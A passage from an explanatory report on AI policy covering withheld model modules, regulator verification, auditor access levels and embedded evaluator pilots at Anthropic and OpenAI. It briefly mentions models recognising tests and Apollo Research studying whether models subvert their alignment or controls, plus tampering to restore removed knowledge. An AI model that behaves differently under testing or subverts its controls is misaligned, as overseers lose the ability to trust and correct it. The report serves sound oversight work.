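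In another arrangement, split deployment, users run most of the model on their own machines while the developer runs the rest. Casper and colleagues report that attackers can easily reconstruct small private portions of a model, at least in the small models researchers have studied. Nobody knows how much harder reconstruction becomes as the model or its private portion grows. The two sides must also exchange data for every token, which slows the model down. GRAM would slow it further, because it puts part of each module in every layer.

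A developer could also encrypt the weights it publishes so that people can run the model only on inputs the developer has encrypted for them. Current methods can handle models with tens of millions of weights, but Kimi K3 is at least 28,000 times too large for them.

Whether withholding a module is good policy depends on the subject. Relatively few people need detailed virology, and many of them work for institutions that a developer could check. Cybersecurity is much less suitable for withholding. GRAM removed less of it than of the other subjects, and Anthropic warns that some dual-use capabilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly. A developer would also have far more defenders to vet. Antirez argues that open-source maintainers outside the AI companies' special programmes already miss security bugs, while well-equipped attackers can use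 the strongest models or train open ones to find them.

### What a regulator would have to check

A developer's promise that it had removed the virology module would not be enough. A regulator would need evidence about several things:

- Which text trained which weights. Casper and colleagues describe "proof of training" methods, which use cryptography to show that a model went through a particular process while keeping details private.
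- Whether the published file is the one that testers examined. Comparing digital fingerprints of the two files would settle this.
- How much effort it takes to restore the knowledge. Testers would have to attack the model in several ways, because one that resists one kind of tampering may fail against another. No standard set of attacks exists yet.
- What the model can do when someone gives it scientific papers or a search tool.
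- Who can use the complete version, and how well the developer protects it from theft.

Readable weights would be most useful for finding any virology left in the published part. Regulators now have to use tests to estimate how much remains. But a tool that reads weights would need testing too. Someone other than its maker should plant knowledge in a model and measure how often the tool finds it. Knowledge from ordinary training is probably harder to find, so the tool would probably miss more of it than this test suggests.

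A national regulator can demand training records only from developers it has power over. Amodei argues that testing would work only if it were global, and thinks even the Chinese government might cooperate, since it also has an interest in preventing biological weapons made with AI. Without cooperation, a regulator could download a foreign open-weight model and test it, but by then everyone else could download it too.

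### Closed weights and outside evaluators

One argument for wider access is that when a company keeps its weights private, outsiders can't inspect them and have to rely on what the company tells them. Better interpretability tools would strengthen this argument, because outsiders with access could learn much more from the weights.

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors should have more access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send a model inputs and look at its outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the activations and the ability to fine-tune the model. They also describe "outside-the-box" access, which covers the training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results. As far as the public knew in January 2024, companies had given outside auditors of the leading closed models mainly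 black-box access.

They argued that studying a model's internals could help establish the "presence or lack" of particular capabilities, which questioning the model alone can't do. In their example, an auditor wants to know whether a model tells conservatives and liberals what they want to hear. If a classifier could not predict a user's politics from the model's activations, this would be better evidence that the model doesn't pander than a set of sample conversations. But another classifier might still succeed, and a capable model will probably represent the user's politics whether or not it panders.

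Their argument for letting auditors fine-tune models has held up better, as the experiments on unlearning show. By contrast, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the necessary minimum and examines when an auditor needs more. Black-box tests are easy to repeat, work on any kind of model and carry less risk of leaks. The paper also says that the results of these tests are guaranteed to reflect how the system behaves in practice, which is harder to accept now that models sometimes recognise tests.

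None of this requires a company to publish its weights. The 2024 paper by Casper and colleagues proposes letting auditors work in secure rooms at the company, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors to nuclear sites, or run their analyses through an interface that doesn't let them copy the weights. The interface needs careful design, because someone could reconstruct the weights from some combinations of internal numbers.

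Companies have since moved in this direction. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools. Anthropic can't veto their conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require some redactions.

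The first result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, not what its models know. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, so readers at least know that much of the evidence is missing.

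OpenAI followed on 16 November with four groups of assessors, announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to the announcement, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the company gives them the access each assessment needs, which can include intermediate versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems.

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that they will investigate whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls.
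- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results.
- Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's own alignment tests. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted report, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
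- Goodfire will analyse the internals of models during training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some.

OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman had promised employee-level access. Transluce says its own access is "not comparable" to that, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the pilot much more restrictive than the promise. The four assignments concern alignment and safeguards, and only Goodfire's focuses on model internals. An evaluator could complete any of them without finding out what information about pathogens a model contains.

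Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies, and only the authority that Anthropic chooses to give it. The last objection applies to every voluntary arrangement, because the company can end an evaluator's access. Open weights are a more dependable basis for outside scrutiny because a company can't take them back once it has published them, though this also makes releasing them dangerous.

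Published weights would still not give outsiders everything they need to evaluate a model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught problems like the break-in at Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. To investigate such problems, evaluators need earlier versions of the model and the company's records, which developers don't normally publish with the weights.
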